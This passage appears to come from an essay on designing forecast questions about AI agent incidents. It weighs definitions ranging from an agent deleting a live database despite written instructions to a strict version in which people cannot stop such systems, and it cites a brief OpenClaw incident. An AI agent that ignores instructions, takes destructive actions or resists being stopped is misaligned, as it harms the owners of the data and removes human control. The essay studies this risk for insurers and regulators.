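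### What each forecast would be good for

The broad version is nearly useless as a yes-or-no question, because it would probably resolve yes in January. It works better as a numerical question, such as how many incidents the panel will confirm during the year. Hosting companies and insurers could use that forecast to decide how much to spend on backups and delays before deletion. They would also need an estimate of how much people use agents, or they might mistake growth in use for growing carelessness. The any-one rule has much the same use and weakness.

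A forecast on the middle version would help a company decide whether a written instruction is enough to protect a live database. If the probability is high, the company should limit the agent's permissions instead. A low probability is less informative, since it may only mean that victims don't publish their logs. The all-three rule is narrower and mostly useful to someone looking for the worst kind of accident, such as an insurer deciding what to exclude from a policy. A points total is more useful to investigators who have many incidents and time to examine only a few.

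Only the strict version bears directly on whether people can still stop these systems, so it is the one for regulators and emergency planners. But forecasters would learn very slowly who was right. If one forecaster says 1% every year and another says 5%, 20 years without a yes would favor the first by only about 2.3 to 1. Asking the same question with five minutes instead of thirty would probably produce some yes answers sooner, and Yue's incident with OpenClaw, which lasted a few minutes, suggests that such cases may not be far off.
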